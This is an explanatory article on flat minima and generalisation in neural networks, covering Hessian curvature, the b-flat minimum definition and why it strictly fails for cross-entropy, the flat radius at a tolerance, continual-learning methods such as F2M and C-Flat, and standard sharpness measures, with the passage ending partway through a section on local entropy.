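# Flat minima and generalisation in neural networks: b-flatness, sharpness and test performance

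## What does it mean for a trained network to sit in a flat minimum?

A flat minimum is a setting of a neural network's weights at which the network fits its training data and keeps fitting it when the weights change a little. At a sharp minimum, the network fits the data equally well, but a small change in the weights spoils the fit. Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in the 1990s that networks in flat minima do better on unseen data, and researchers have debated the idea ever since. Part of the difficulty is that "flat" has slightly different meanings in different works, as *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (2017) points out. Under one strict definition, a minimum is b-flat if the training loss stays constant when every weight moves by up to b in either direction.

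### Weights, loss and error

The weights are the numbers that training adjusts. Listed in order, they are the coordinates of a point: a network with two weights is a point on a plane, and a network with a million weights is a point in a space of a million dimensions. At every such point w the training loss has a value,

L(w) = (ℓ₁(w) + ℓ₂(w) + … + ℓₙ(w)) / n,

where ℓᵢ(w) is the network's penalty on the i-th of n training examples. For classification the usual penalty is cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct label. Plotted over the space of weights, the training loss forms a surface, the loss landscape. Training starts at random weights and moves downhill. The standard method, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), estimates the slope at each step from a small random batch of examples.

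Training error is a cruder measure, the fraction of training examples that the network gets wrong. A network that gives the correct label a probability of 0.6 on every example has zero training error, and so does one that gives it 0.99, but their training losses are 0.51 and 0.01. This matters for flatness because the error can stay at zero across a region where the loss varies.

The generalisation gap is a network's loss or error on unseen test data minus its loss or error on the training data. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2017) trained Inception, an image classifier with about 1.65 million weights, on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. Without any of the usual aids to generalisation, the network had an error of 0% on the training images and 14.25%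 on the test images, so its generalisation gap in error was 14.25 percentage points.

A network can have a small generalisation gap, the difference between training and test accuracy, and still score poorly on test data. In *Muon Operates Beyond the Edge of Stability*, Čović, Lipshitz and colleagues (2026) trained a CIFAR-10 network with several optimisers, the algorithms that turn slopes into weight updates. With SGD, test accuracy was 92% when the learning rate (the step size) shrank during training and 80% when it stayed fixed. The average gap stayed between 4 and 8 points for every optimiser under both regimes, so a flatness measure that tracked the gap perfectly could still miss a 12-point difference in test accuracy. Researchers also define the gap differently. Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues (2016), whose paper *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning* brought flat minima back into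 discussion, use "generalization gap" to mean the drop in test accuracy when training uses large batches instead of small ones.

### Why there are many solutions

Zhang and colleagues also trained the Inception network on CIFAR-10 images with random labels. It again reached 100% training accuracy but scored 9.78% on the test images, about what guessing among ten classes would give. Since the network can fit random labels, a perfect fit to the training data is weak evidence that it has learned something general.

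A network is over-parametrised when it has more weights than the training data can pin down. Take a model with two weights whose output is w₁a + w₂b for an input (a, b), and give it one training example, the input (1, 1) with the answer 1. Every pair of weights that adds up to 1 fits perfectly. The pairs (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both solutions, but on the new input (1, 0) the first outputs 1 and the second outputs 0. The training example removes one degree of freedom and leaves the other free to vary. Cooper (2018), in *The loss landscape of overparameterized neural networks*, proved the general version for squared loss and smooth networks. With N weights, n training examples and N larger than n, the weights with zero training loss, where any exist, typically form a smooth surface of N − n dimensions. If the network has ten outputs per example, each example removes ten dimensions. Even then,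 a network of Inception's size with 50,000 examples would have more than a million dimensions of perfect solutions.

Real networks have bad solutions as well as good ones on that surface, and ordinary training can reach both. In *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them*, Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas (2019) trained ResNet-18, a common image network, on CIFAR-10 with plain SGD. From random starting weights, it reached 100% training accuracy and 84.8% test accuracy. They then started from a network that had first learned to fit randomly labelled copies of the images. Training it on the correct labels again gave 100% training accuracy, but test accuracy was 56.0%. From this second start, the weights moved by only about a fifth of their overall size, compared with nearly all of it from the random start, so SGD had stopped at a perfect fit close by. With data augmentation (training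 on randomly cropped and flipped images) and a penalty on large weights, both starts ended above 94% test accuracy.

The 84.8% network and the 56.0% network both have zero training error, so something else must distinguish them. The starting point and the penalties matter, and flatness is another candidate. It is also possible that no special property is needed because good solutions are more common than bad ones. *Do highly over-parameterized neural networks generalize since bad solutions are rare?* (2022) tested this on small networks by repeatedly drawing random weights until they fitted the training set perfectly. With 30 training examples, more than three quarters of the perfect fits had a test error below 0.2, and bad fits became rarer as the training set grew.

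### Curvature: the Hessian, its top eigenvalue and its trace

Measuring flatness usually starts from curvature. Suppose the training loss of a two-weight network near its minimum is

L(w₁, w₂) = 0.01 + 5w₁² + 0.05w₂².

The minimum is at (0, 0), where the loss is 0.01. A step of 0.1 along w₁ raises the loss to 0.06, and the same step along w₂ raises it only to 0.0105. The loss surface is a long valley, steep across and nearly level along its floor. The second derivative of the loss is 10 along w₁ and 0.1 along w₂. Near the minimum, the loss rises by half the second derivative times the square of the distance moved.

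The Hessian is the table of all the second derivatives of the loss, with one row and one column for each weight. Here it has 10 and 0.1 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Its eigenvalues are the curvatures along its eigenvectors, which are perpendicular directions that usually mix many weights. The largest eigenvalue is the curvature in the most sharply curved direction, here 10. The trace is the sum of the eigenvalues, here 10.1.

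The top eigenvalue and the trace can rank the same pair of minima in opposite orders. A round bowl with a curvature of 6 in both directions has a top eigenvalue of 6 and a trace of 12, so it is flatter than the valley by top eigenvalue and sharper by trace. The top eigenvalue reflects the worst-case rise in loss for a small step, and the trace reflects the average rise. A step of length 0.1 in the worst direction raises the loss by 0.05 in the valley and 0.03 in the bowl, while a step of that length in a random direction raises it by about 0.025 on average in the valley and 0.03 in the bowl.

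The minima of over-parametrised networks are not simple bowls. Cooper showed that at a typical perfect solution, N − n of the Hessian's eigenvalues are exactly zero, because the loss does not change along the surface of solutions. Every such minimum is therefore flat in most directions, and the distinction between sharp and flat minima concerns the few that remain. Measurements show a similar pattern. Huang and Deng's review, *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026), describes the Hessians of trained networks as having a handful of large eigenvalues and a broad mass near zero, and Keskar and colleagues found that the loss around their sharp solutions rose steeply in only about 5% of the space.

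Flatness can identify good solutions only if curvature differs between solutions and varies with what the network does on new data. Two small models show how each condition can fail. In the model above that adds its two weighted inputs, with squared loss, the Hessian is the same at every solution, so curvature cannot distinguish (1, 0) from (0, 1), although they give different answers. *How to Escape Sharp Minima with Random Perturbations* (Ahn, Jadbabaie and Sra, 2024) considers the loss (w₁w₂ − 1)², whose minima lie on the curve w₁w₂ = 1. The Hessian has eigenvalues 4 and 0 at (1, 1), and 8.5 and 0 at (2, ½). The second point is about twice as sharp, but a network that uses only the product w₁w₂ computes the same function at both, so its sharpness depends on which weights represent that function.

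### The hypothesis and the shifted curve

The flat-minimum hypothesis holds that, among solutions that fit the training data about equally well, those whose weights can change without raising the training loss much generalise better. Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, distinguish it from the volume hypothesis, which holds that training tends to find flat minima because they occupy more volume. A minimum twice as wide along each of N weights has 2ᴺ times the volume, so the difference is enormous for a large network. Either hypothesis could be true without the other, since training might find flat minima that generalise no better than sharp ones, or miss flat minima that do generalise better.

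The usual argument for the hypothesis is a drawing, best known in the version by Keskar and colleagues. It shows training loss against the weights as a curve with two equally deep valleys, one wide and one narrow. The test loss is the same curve shifted slightly to the side. At the training minima, this shift barely raises the loss in the wide valley but raises it noticeably in the narrow one.

Numbers from the two-weight bowl make the same point. If the test loss is the training loss moved by 0.1 in the shallow direction, the network's loss on test data is 0.0105 instead of 0.01, and if the move is in the steep direction it is 0.06. *ZENITH* (2026) writes this as a bound on the generalisation gap in loss:

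test loss − training loss ≤ ½ × top eigenvalue × (size of the shift)².

The bound is tight only if the shift points in the steepest direction. If the shift's direction is unrelated to the curvature, the expected rise is ½ × (trace ÷ N) × (size of the shift)², which is far smaller than the bound in a network with few steep directions. So the drawing does not show which measure of flatness should matter.

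All of this assumes that replacing the training data with test data acts on the loss like a small shift of the weights. For some models this is exactly true, apart from a constant added to the loss. Suppose a model has one weight, w, and predicts w for every example, under squared loss. If the training answers average 2.0 and the test answers average 2.1, the two loss curves are parabolas of the same width with their lowest points 0.1 apart. The test curve is also higher or lower depending on how scattered the test answers are. The assumption may not hold in a deep network, which can get a new image wrong in a way that no small change of weights would fix.

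*Asymmetric Valleys*, by He, Huang and Yuan, defines the assumed shift between training and test loss and tests for it on ResNet-110, a deeper relative of ResNet-18, trained on CIFAR-10. He and colleagues plotted both losses along a random direction through the trained weights where the loss rose faster on one side than on the other. Shifting the test curve sideways by 0.4 cut the largest mismatch between the curves from 0.22 to 0.03, and other directions, networks and datasets gave similar results. This is decent evidence for a sideways shift along single lines, but it does not fully support the drawing, because they first subtracted the difference between the two curves' minimum losses. A shift, and therefore flatness acting through a shift, cannot explain any part of the generalisation gap that lies in that difference.

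### Explaining, predicting and improving

Discussions of flat minima often conflate three questions: whether flatness explains why networks generalise, whether it predicts which networks will, and whether aiming for it in training makes them generalise better. Evidence that flatness does one of these things is only weak evidence that it does the others.

Sharpness can predict generalisation if the two are correlated, even if one does not cause the other. In experiments by Čović and colleagues, runs with higher sharpness had larger gaps between training and test accuracy when the optimiser and learning rate were fixed. The correlation was between 0.45 and 0.69, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relation, for a version of sharpness that scales each weight's perturbation to the weight's size. The relation was weaker across optimisers. Solutions from Muon, a recent optimiser, had less than half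 the sharpness of those from SGD, but their gap was not comparably smaller. The correlation did not appear when the learning rate decayed during training, which gave every optimiser its best accuracy.

Flatness could correlate with good test performance without causing it, for example if some third factor, such as the size of the training steps, lowered both sharpness and test error. Results from Fan and colleagues also cast doubt on the hypothesis that flatness explains generalisation. They trained the same small network on all 60,000 images of MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and on only 60 of them, then compared the two solutions in the loss landscape of the 60. The solution from the full set was sharper, but it scored 97.7% on test images, against 67.5% for the other. Flatness in the landscape of the smaller set therefore does not explain why more data helps. When they held the data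 fixed and varied only the training method, flatter solutions did tend to test better, so the hypothesis may hold for solutions trained on the same dataset but not for those trained on different datasets.

Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) lowers the highest training loss in a small ball around the current weights. It often raises test accuracy, but that alone does not show that flatness was the cause. Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025), in *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, compared image networks trained with and without SAM, weight penalties and data augmentation, using sharpness measures that do not change when a network's layers are rescaled. The networks trained with these methods often ended in sharper minima than those trained without them, and still did better on test data. A method designed to find flat minima can evidently improve a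 network's test performance without leaving it in one.

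## What is a b-flat minimum?

A b-flat minimum is defined using a box around the trained weights, whereas curvature measures how quickly the training loss rises near a solution. *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting in Incremental Few-Shot Learning by Finding Flat Minima* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2021) defined the term for F2M, a method for teaching an image classifier new classes without ruining its accuracy on the old ones.

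### A box around the solution

Let w* be the trained weights and b a positive number. Then w* is a b-flat minimum of the training loss L if

1. L(w* + ε) = L(w*) for every ε whose entries all lie between −b and b, and
2. there are weight vectors c₁ < w* − b and c₂ > w* + b such that L(w) > L(w*) whenever c₁ < w < w* − b or w* + b < w < c₂.

Here, an inequality between two vectors means that the inequality holds for every weight. With two weights, the first condition describes a square of side 2b centred on the solution, and with N weights it describes a box with 2ᴺ corners, within which all the weights may move at once.

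The second condition requires the loss to rise just outside the box at only two of the 2ᴺ corners, the one where every weight has increased by b and the one where every weight has decreased by b. On a square, these are the top right and bottom left corners. Along the sides and at the other two corners, the loss can stay constant or even fall.

Some of this freedom is useful because over-parametrised networks have long valley floors, and a condition that required the loss to rise on every side of the box would exclude them. For example, the loss max(0, |w₁ + w₂| − 2) is zero in a diagonal strip and rises on both sides of it. The origin is b-flat with b = 1, although the strip extends forever in the direction where w₁ increases and w₂ decreases.

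This weakness appears when one weight changes sign. The loss max(0, |w₁ − w₂| − 2) has the same landscape in mirror image, and the largest square of constant loss around the origin still has b = 1. But the loss now rises at the top left and bottom right corners and stays at zero beyond the top right one, so the second condition fails for every b. Under the definition as written, the origin is therefore a b-flat minimum in one landscape but not in its mirror image. The second condition is useful because it makes b the largest half-width that works, but it is simpler to define b directly as the largest number for which the first condition holds.

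Hochreiter and Schmidhuber used a similar box before F2M, in *Simplifying Neural Nets by Discovering Flat Minima* (1994), but theirs differs in two ways. The training loss can vary inside the box as long as it stays under a ceiling, which they called the tolerable error. Each weight also has its own half-width, the furthest it can move in either direction while the others move within theirs. Their algorithm looks for the solution whose box has the largest volume, because its weights need the fewest bits to write down.

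The two-weight bowl L = 0.01 + 5w₁² + 0.05w₂² shows the effect of giving each weight its own half-width. If the ceiling is 0.06, the loss may rise by 0.05. A square box reaches the ceiling at its corners when 5.05b² = 0.05, which gives b ≈ 0.1 and an area of 0.04. The largest rectangle under the same ceiling has half-widths of 0.07 along w₁ and 0.7 along w₂, and its area is 0.2, five times as large. The steep weight, w₁, almost entirely determines the single b. In the rectangle, each weight accounts for half of the permitted rise at the corners. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber impose a similar rule, under which moving any one weight by its half-width changes the network's outputs by the same amount.

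### Why the strict form almost never holds

Shi and colleagues note that minima that strictly satisfy their definition "may not even exist". For the losses usually used to train classifiers, such minima provably do not exist.

A classifier gives each class k a score sₖ and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, pₖ = exp(sₖ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ). Each score normally includes an output bias, a weight that simply adds a constant to it. The cross-entropy on an example with correct label y is −log p_y. Differentiating it twice with respect to the bias of class k gives

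pₖ(1 − pₖ).

A softmax probability pₖ is always strictly between 0 and 1, so the second derivative of the cross-entropy loss with respect to an output bias, pₖ(1 − pₖ), is positive on every example, and so is its average over the training set. The training loss therefore curves upwards everywhere as one bias changes, and cannot be constant over any range of that bias. Every box with b above 0 includes such a range, so the loss is not constant on any such box, at a minimum or anywhere else. In a network without output biases, the same argument applies to the weights of the last layer, where the second derivative for a weight fed by an activation h is pₖ(1 − pₖ)h².

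A very small increase in loss can make b exactly 0. For example, if a two-class network gives the correct label a probability of 0.99, lowering that label's bias by 0.01 is enough, although it raises the loss on the example only from 0.01005 to 0.01015.

With cross-entropy, a network that classifies every training example correctly can always lower its loss by scaling up its scores. Training therefore stops where the loss still slopes gently downward, so the final weights are not strictly a minimum.

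With other losses, the training loss of a smooth network also cannot be constant on a box around a minimum. With activation functions such as tanh, and squared loss or cross-entropy, the training loss is an analytic function of the weights, so its values in any small region determine its values everywhere. If it were constant on a box, it would be constant over the whole space of weights, and training could not have lowered it. Cooper's result that most directions at a perfect solution are flat does not change this, because a box extends in every direction and curvature in just one direction makes the loss vary. ReLU networks do have some exactly flat directions. If a unit outputs zero on every training example, its incoming weights can move a little without changing the training loss, but moving the network's other weights can still change it.

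Two common quantities, training error and the hinge loss, do allow b above 0. If a network classifies every training example correctly with no ties, a small enough change in the weights leaves every example correctly classified, so the training error stays at zero. The hinge loss is max(0, 1 − m), where m is the example's margin, the score for the correct side of the decision. It is exactly zero once every margin exceeds 1, and it stays zero until the weights move far enough to bring some margin down to 1.

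### The flat radius at tolerance τ

The natural repair is to allow a small rise, as Hochreiter and Schmidhuber did. The flat radius at tolerance τ is the largest b such that

L(w* + ε) − L(w*) ≤ τ for every ε whose entries all lie between −b and b.

At a minimum of the loss with τ = 0, the flat radius is the b of the strict definition. For any τ above 0, a continuous loss has a flat radius above 0 at every solution, so every minimum is flat to some degree and the radius measures how flat. In the bowl above, the flat radius is 0 at τ = 0 and about 0.1 at τ = 0.05. In the two-class network with a probability of 0.99, the flat radius at τ = 0.01 would be about 0.35 if only the two output biases could move.

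The same definition works for training error, with the error in place of L. With n training examples, error changes in steps of 1/n, so every tolerance below 1/n gives the same radius as τ = 0. A flat radius therefore means little without its tolerance and an indication of whether it refers to loss or error.

A classifier with two weights, w and c, shows how to calculate b-flatness. It predicts "positive" when wx + c is above 0 and "negative" when it is below. The weights are w = 1 and c = 0, and the two training points are x = −2, labelled negative, and x = 1, labelled positive. The classifier gets both right, with scores of −2 and 1.

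Now let w and c each move by up to b. For the point x = 1, the worst case is that both fall by b, which gives a score of (1 − b) − b = 1 − 2b. This is positive when b is below 0.5. For the point x = −2, the worst case is that w falls and c rises by b, which gives −2(1 − b) + b = −2 + 3b. This is negative when b is below 2/3. The first limit is tighter, so the training error stays at zero up to b = 0.5, where w = 0.5 and c = −0.5 put the point x = 1 exactly on the boundary.

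The same reasoning gives a rule for any linear classifier. Write yᵢ for the label of example i, as +1 or −1, and mᵢ = yᵢ(w·xᵢ + c) for its margin. If every weight and the bias move by at most b, the margin can fall by at most b(1 + Σⱼ|xᵢⱼ|), and it falls by exactly that much when each weight moves in its most damaging direction. The example stays correct as long as b is below its margin divided by (1 + Σⱼ|xᵢⱼ|). The flat radius for zero training error is the smallest such ratio over the training set:

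b = minᵢ mᵢ / (1 + Σⱼ|xᵢⱼ|).

In the example, the ratios are 1/2 and 2/3. Changing c from 0 to 0.2 makes both 0.6, so the classifier with w = 1 and c = 0.2 fits the same two points and has a larger flat radius.

b tends to be small because the divisor is large. A CIFAR image has 3,072 input values. If their average absolute size is 0.5, the divisor is 1,537, and a linear classifier with a margin of 1 on that image has a flat radius of at most 0.00065. The radius is this small because the effects of thousands of tiny weight changes add up when they all shift the output in the same direction.

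The classifier also shows a problem with the second condition of Shi and colleagues. When w and c both fall by slightly more than 0.5, the point x = 1 is misclassified and the error rises. When w and c both rise by slightly more than 0.5, the two points are still classified correctly. The error therefore rises beyond only one of the two corners, so under a literal reading of the definition this classifier is not b-flat for any b.

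Deeper networks have no such formula, because changes to the weights in different layers multiply, and with a million weights the box has too many corners to check. *Continual Learning with Guarantees via Weight Interval Constraints* (2022) bounds the worst loss in a box by interval arithmetic, which calculates with ranges rather than single numbers. Each weight becomes a range, and passing a training example through the network layer by layer gives a lower and upper bound on each unit's value for any weights in the box. The loss is then computed from the lower bound on the correct class's score and the upper bounds on the others. This loss is at least as large as the loss anywhere in the box, so if it exceeds the original loss by no more than τ, the flat radius is at least that of the box.

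The bound can be much too pessimistic. Suppose one hidden unit raises the scores of two classes by the same amount. A change in that unit can't affect which class scores higher, but the interval calculation uses a low value of the unit for one class and a high value for the other. So a box that fails the interval test may still be flat.

### How F2M looks for a flat box and uses it

F2M is for classifiers that learn in stages. In its main experiment, a ResNet-18 first learns 60 of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs with 500 training images per class. Eight more sessions each add five new classes, with only five training images per class. After every session, the network is tested on images from all the classes seen so far.

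The difficulty is catastrophic forgetting, which occurs because training on new examples changes weights that the old classes depend on. When Shi and colleagues fine-tuned the network with none of F2M's safeguards, test accuracy fell from 65.18% after the first session to 6.45% after the last. Freezing the network after the first session worked far better, with a final accuracy of 43.83%, above all the published methods in their comparison. The frozen network stores a prototype for each class, which is the average internal representation of that class's training images, and assigns a test image to the class with the nearest prototype. It can learn a new class by adding a prototype, without changing any weights.

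F2M lets each weight move by at most b, which the paper sets to 0.01. During the first session, each training step draws two to four random noise vectors with every entry between −b and b. The method adds each vector in turn to the weights of the last four or eight convolutional layers, computes the loss, and restores the weights. It then updates the weights to lower the average of these losses. An extra penalty limits how far the noise shifts the class prototypes, since the prototypes saved in the first session must stay accurate after the weights move.

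In the later sessions, the network trains on the new classes as usual, and F2M clamps the weights after each update. A weight that ended the first session at 0.300 can move between 0.290 and 0.310, and if an update takes it to 0.315, F2M sets it to 0.310.

If the first-session solution were strictly b-flat, no weights inside the box could have a higher training loss on the old classes, so keeping the weights there would prevent forgetting as measured by that loss. This argument needs no assumption about unseen data. But F2M only approximates a b-flat minimum. It uses a few random draws per step to lower the average loss in the box, and the loss can still be high at some corners when the average is low. It also adds noise to only part of the network.

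To check that F2M found a flatter region, Shi and colleagues added noise to the trained weights 1,000 times and averaged the squared change in loss. On the training set this score was 0.2993 for the baseline and 0.0506 for F2M, about six times lower. On the test set it was 0.4582 for the baseline and 0.0800 for F2M. Combining these scores with the reported variances shows that, on the training data, the average loss under noise differed from the undisturbed loss by about 0.39 for the baseline and 0.14 for F2M. F2M had clearly found a flatter region, though the loss there was still not close to constant. Because the training had directly lowered the loss under random noise, the scores mainly confirm that the optimisation worked.

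Shi and colleagues also varied b. The figures below are test accuracies on CIFAR-100, in per cent.

| b | 60 base classes, after session 1 | All 100 classes, after session 9 | 60 base classes, after session 9 | 40 new classes, after session 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0025 | 64.85 | 44.16 | 59.58 | 21.03 |
| 0.005 | 64.67 | 44.54 | 59.69 | 21.81 |
| 0.01 | 64.81 | 44.58 | 59.73 | 21.86 |
| 0.02 | 64.71 | 44.67 | 59.44 | 22.52 |
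| 0.04 | 63.30 | 43.75 | 58.38 | 21.80 |
| 0.08 | 62.25 | 43.04 | 57.21 | 21.77 |

A small box leaves too little room to learn the new classes, which do worst at b = 0.0025. A large one costs accuracy on the base classes before any new class has arrived, and Shi and colleagues take this as a sign that good minima may not have large flat regions around them. In between, the choice hardly matters, and the final accuracy varies by only 1.6 points over the whole range. The fall on the base classes between session 1 and session 9 is not all forgetting either, because by the end each image has 100 possible labels instead of 60. (The main results match the row for b = 0.02, not the stated setting of 0.01, but the two rows differ by only a tenth of a point.)

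The next table compares F2M with the frozen baseline on three image datasets. The last column shows results for a network whose classifier Shi and colleagues retrained on all data from every session. They use these results as an approximate upper limit.

| Dataset | Session 1: baseline | Session 1: F2M | Last session: baseline | Last session: F2M | Last session: retrained on all data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
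| CIFAR-100 | 65.18 | 64.71 | 43.83 | 44.67 | 45.28 |
| miniImageNet | 67.30 | 67.28 | 43.88 | 44.65 | 44.85 |
| CUB-200 (birds) | 80.87 | 81.07 | 58.12 | 60.26 | 61.08 |

On CIFAR-100, the flatter network (F2M) was slightly less accurate on the task it first learned (64.71% against 65.18%) but more accurate after all nine sessions (44.67% against 43.83%). The same pattern appears in five further comparisons that divide the classes differently. F2M finished ahead in all eight comparisons, by 0.5 to 2.1 points. It started behind in seven, though by 0.03 points or less in three of those. The final gains are reliable with respect to the choice of new images, since the 95% confidence intervals over ten runs extend at most 0.3 points either side. The first-session figures have no intervals, so the small deficits may be due to chance. A sixfold drop in the noise score did not raise test accuracy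 on the original classes.

Shi and colleagues removed parts of F2M one at a time to separate the effect of the flat region from the effect of clamping. All figures are accuracies on CIFAR-100 after the last session. Flat training without clamping reached 36.01%, compared with 6.45% for unprotected fine-tuning, although this version also kept F2M's two adjustments to the prototypes. Clamping around an ordinary minimum reached 42.55%, which is 1.3 points worse than leaving the network frozen. Clamping around the flat minimum reached 44.67%, which is 0.8 points better than leaving it frozen. So clamping prevented most of the forgetting, and adding flat training, with its prototype adjustments, made fine-tuning slightly better than freezing the network.

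The results therefore support the claim that a flat minimum makes a network forget less when its weights change later, but not the claim that it improves performance on test data from the original task. Shi and colleagues also think the method is unsuitable when each new class has many examples, because the small box would then limit learning.

### Later work: smaller boxes, and balls instead of boxes

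In continual learning, where networks learn a sequence of tasks, some later research keeps the box and tries to make it wider or more secure, while other research drops it and trains for low worst-case sharpness.

Ma'sum, Pratama and colleagues (2024), in *Unsupervised Few-Shot Continual Learning for Remote Sensing Image Scene Classification*, kept F2M's noise between −b and b and its later clamping. To widen the flat region, they added a term that pushes the network's outputs towards a uniform distribution. They argue that F2M estimates the flat region badly when the first task is small. In their experiments on satellite and aerial images, F2M had labels for only a tenth of the first task's images. On RSICB-256, it scored 21.78% after the first session, against 41.71% for the frozen baseline, and with five images per new class it ended at 14.64% against 28.50%. On RESISC45, the two were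 within a point of each other. Their own method scored far higher than either, but it also learned from all the unlabelled images, so its lead is little evidence of the flat region's effect.

*Continual Learning with Guarantees via Weight Interval Constraints* developed its interval bounds for InterContiNet, a method that uses the box more strictly. Each task ends with a box of weights instead of a single point, and the half-widths can differ between weights. Training on the next task must find a smaller box inside the previous one. The interval calculation bounds the worst loss on the old task anywhere in the old box, so it also bounds that task's loss after any later training, and therefore forgetting. F2M has no such guarantee, because it samples its box and never checks the worst point. InterContiNet's boxes can only shrink as tasks accumulate, which leaves less room to learn.

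The second line of work replaces the box with a ball, the set of all weights within a distance ρ of the current ones. C-Flat, an optimiser for continual learning, minimises the highest loss in the ball, as SAM does, plus a multiple of the steepest slope in it. C-Flat does not clamp the weights afterwards, so it relies on the flat region being wide enough to contain the changes the next task makes to them.

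In *C-Flat++*, Li, Yuan and colleagues (2025) added it to seven existing continual-learning methods in eight settings each. Average accuracy rose in 52 of the 56 cases, and the mean gain was 0.7 to 1.9 points depending on the setting. The largest loss was 2.6 points. Average accuracy is the mean of the scores after each session on all the classes seen so far, so it does not separate less forgetting from better initial learning of each task. F2M's comparison separates the two because it reports the first session on its own.

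C-Flat needs four backward passes at each step, where SGD needs one. C-Flat++ uses C-Flat on only about a quarter to a third of steps, when the slope of the loss suggests a sharp region, and keeps most of the gain. Li, Yuan and colleagues (2026) found in *A Faster Path to Continual Learning* that part of the extra gradient changes slowly enough to reuse for several steps, which makes training up to 1.25 times as fast as with the original C-Flat.

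The gains from reducing worst-case sharpness are also uneven. Chen, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Sharpness*, compared SAM, C-Flat and their own method, FLAD, which perturbs the weights only along the part of the gradient that comes from random batch choice. They added each to a simple replay method, which stores some old images and keeps training on them. On Tiny-ImageNet, average accuracy rose from 39.5% to 41.2% with SAM, 42.0% with C-Flat and 42.4% with FLAD, and runs varied by half a point or less. On CIFAR-10 in five stages, SAM and C-Flat did slightly worse than plain training and FLAD did better by less than a point, but results varied by 5 to 7 points between runs.

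### Forgetting in language models

The best evidence that flatness protects against later changes comes from language models. Developers usually pretrain these on general text and then fine-tune them on narrower data, which can damage their general abilities. In *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, Watts, Li and colleagues (2026) use the standard approximation that the loss rises by half the curvature times the squared distance the weights move. It predicts that, for a given movement during fine-tuning, the loss on the original text rises less if the pretrained model is flatter. This is F2M's argument, except that it tolerates some rise in loss instead of requiring the loss to stay constant, and it does not clamp how far the weights move.

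A model with 60 million weights was pretrained on 192 billion tokens, once with AdamW, a standard optimiser, and once with SAM. After both versions had learned a set of computer code equally well, the loss on the original text had risen by about 0.5 for the AdamW model and 0.1 for the SAM model. SAM can slow training, and a less trained model might forget less for that reason alone, but the SAM models also forgot less than AdamW models with the same pretraining loss. Curvature along the fine-tuning direction was lower for SAM. The formula usually overestimated forgetting, so it gives a rough upper limit.

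In a larger test, they continued training OLMo-2-1B, an open model with about a billion weights, for 50 billion tokens with each optimiser. Before fine-tuning, the SAM version was slightly worse, averaging 42.9 on a set of benchmarks against 43.2. After fine-tuning, it had lost 31% less on one mathematics dataset, 22% less on another and 35% less on a set of instructions, but it was no better on a set of texts about music. This resembles F2M's results on CIFAR-100, where the flatter model was also slightly worse at first but better after its weights had changed.

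Watts and colleagues also compressed the two models by rounding every weight to one of a few values, using four bits per weight. This is closer to a test of the box than fine-tuning is, because rounding moves all the weights at once, each by at most half the gap between neighbouring values. The permitted values are unevenly spaced, so the half-widths differ between weights, as in Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's box. The SAM model lost 40% less benchmark performance than the AdamW model.

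## How does b relate to the usual measures of sharpness?

The flat radius b starts from a permitted rise in loss, τ, and gives a distance. Most measures of sharpness start from a distance and give a rise in loss. Write δ for a change in the weights, and let

S(b) = max L(w + δ) − L(w), over every δ whose entries all lie between −b and b.

S(b) is the worst-case sharpness within a box of half-width b. It never decreases as b grows, and the flat radius at tolerance τ is the largest b with S(b) ≤ τ. A plot of S against b therefore gives both the sharpness at any chosen b and the flat radius at any chosen τ. Papers usually report only a few points on this curve. The curves of two networks can cross, so the network that is flatter at one τ may be sharper at another.

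### The standard measures

Keskar and colleagues also used a box, but larger weights can move further in theirs. Their ε-sharpness is

100 × (max L(w + δ) − L(w)) / (1 + L(w)), with each |δᵢ| at most ε(|wᵢ| + 1).

With ε = 0.001, a weight of 0 can move by 0.001 and a weight of 2 by 0.003. If all the weights are much smaller than 1, the allowed region is nearly a b-box with b = ε. The division by 1 + L(w) has little effect when the training loss is close to zero.

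SAM uses a ball. Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, define sharpness as

max L(w + δ) − L(w), over every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ,

where ‖δ‖ is the ordinary length of δ, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Their general definition allows other kinds of length. If the length of δ is the size of its largest entry, the ball becomes the b-box and the sharpness is S(ρ).

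Average-case sharpness replaces the maximum with a mean. In its plain form, every weight receives independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation ρ, and the sharpness is

mean of L(w + δ) − L(w), with each δᵢ drawn from N(0, ρ²).

Here ρ is the standard deviation of the noise in each weight, not the radius of a ball. In a network with a million weights, this noise has a length of about 1,000ρ, so worst-case and average-case figures for the same ρ describe very different distances. The low-pass filter measure in *Low-Pass Filtering SGD for Recovering Flat Optima* (Bisla, Wang and Choromanska, 2022) is the mean loss under Gaussian noise without L(w) subtracted, so a high training loss also raises the measured sharpness.

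Worst-case sharpness also depends on how many training examples are used to measure it. In *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023) compute the rise in loss on small random sets of m examples and average over the sets. For worst-case sharpness, this average is at least as high as the value for the whole training set, because each small set can have its own worst direction. Worst-case values for different m are therefore not comparable.

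The top eigenvalue λ₁ and the trace of the Hessian describe how the loss changes in the limit of tiny distances from the minimum. Ahn and colleagues divide the trace by the number of weights, N, to compare networks of different sizes.

Like b, volume flatness starts from a permitted rise in loss. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* defines it as the volume of the largest connected region around w in which the loss stays below L(w) + τ. The region can have any shape, so a single steep direction does not limit it the way it limits a box.

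Local entropy measures the share of nearby weights that do as well as w. Pittorino, Lucibello and colleagues (2021), in *Entropic Gradient Descent Algorithms and Wide Flat Minima*, take a ball of radius r around w and define

Φ(w, r) = log(share of the ball where training error is no higher than at w) / N.

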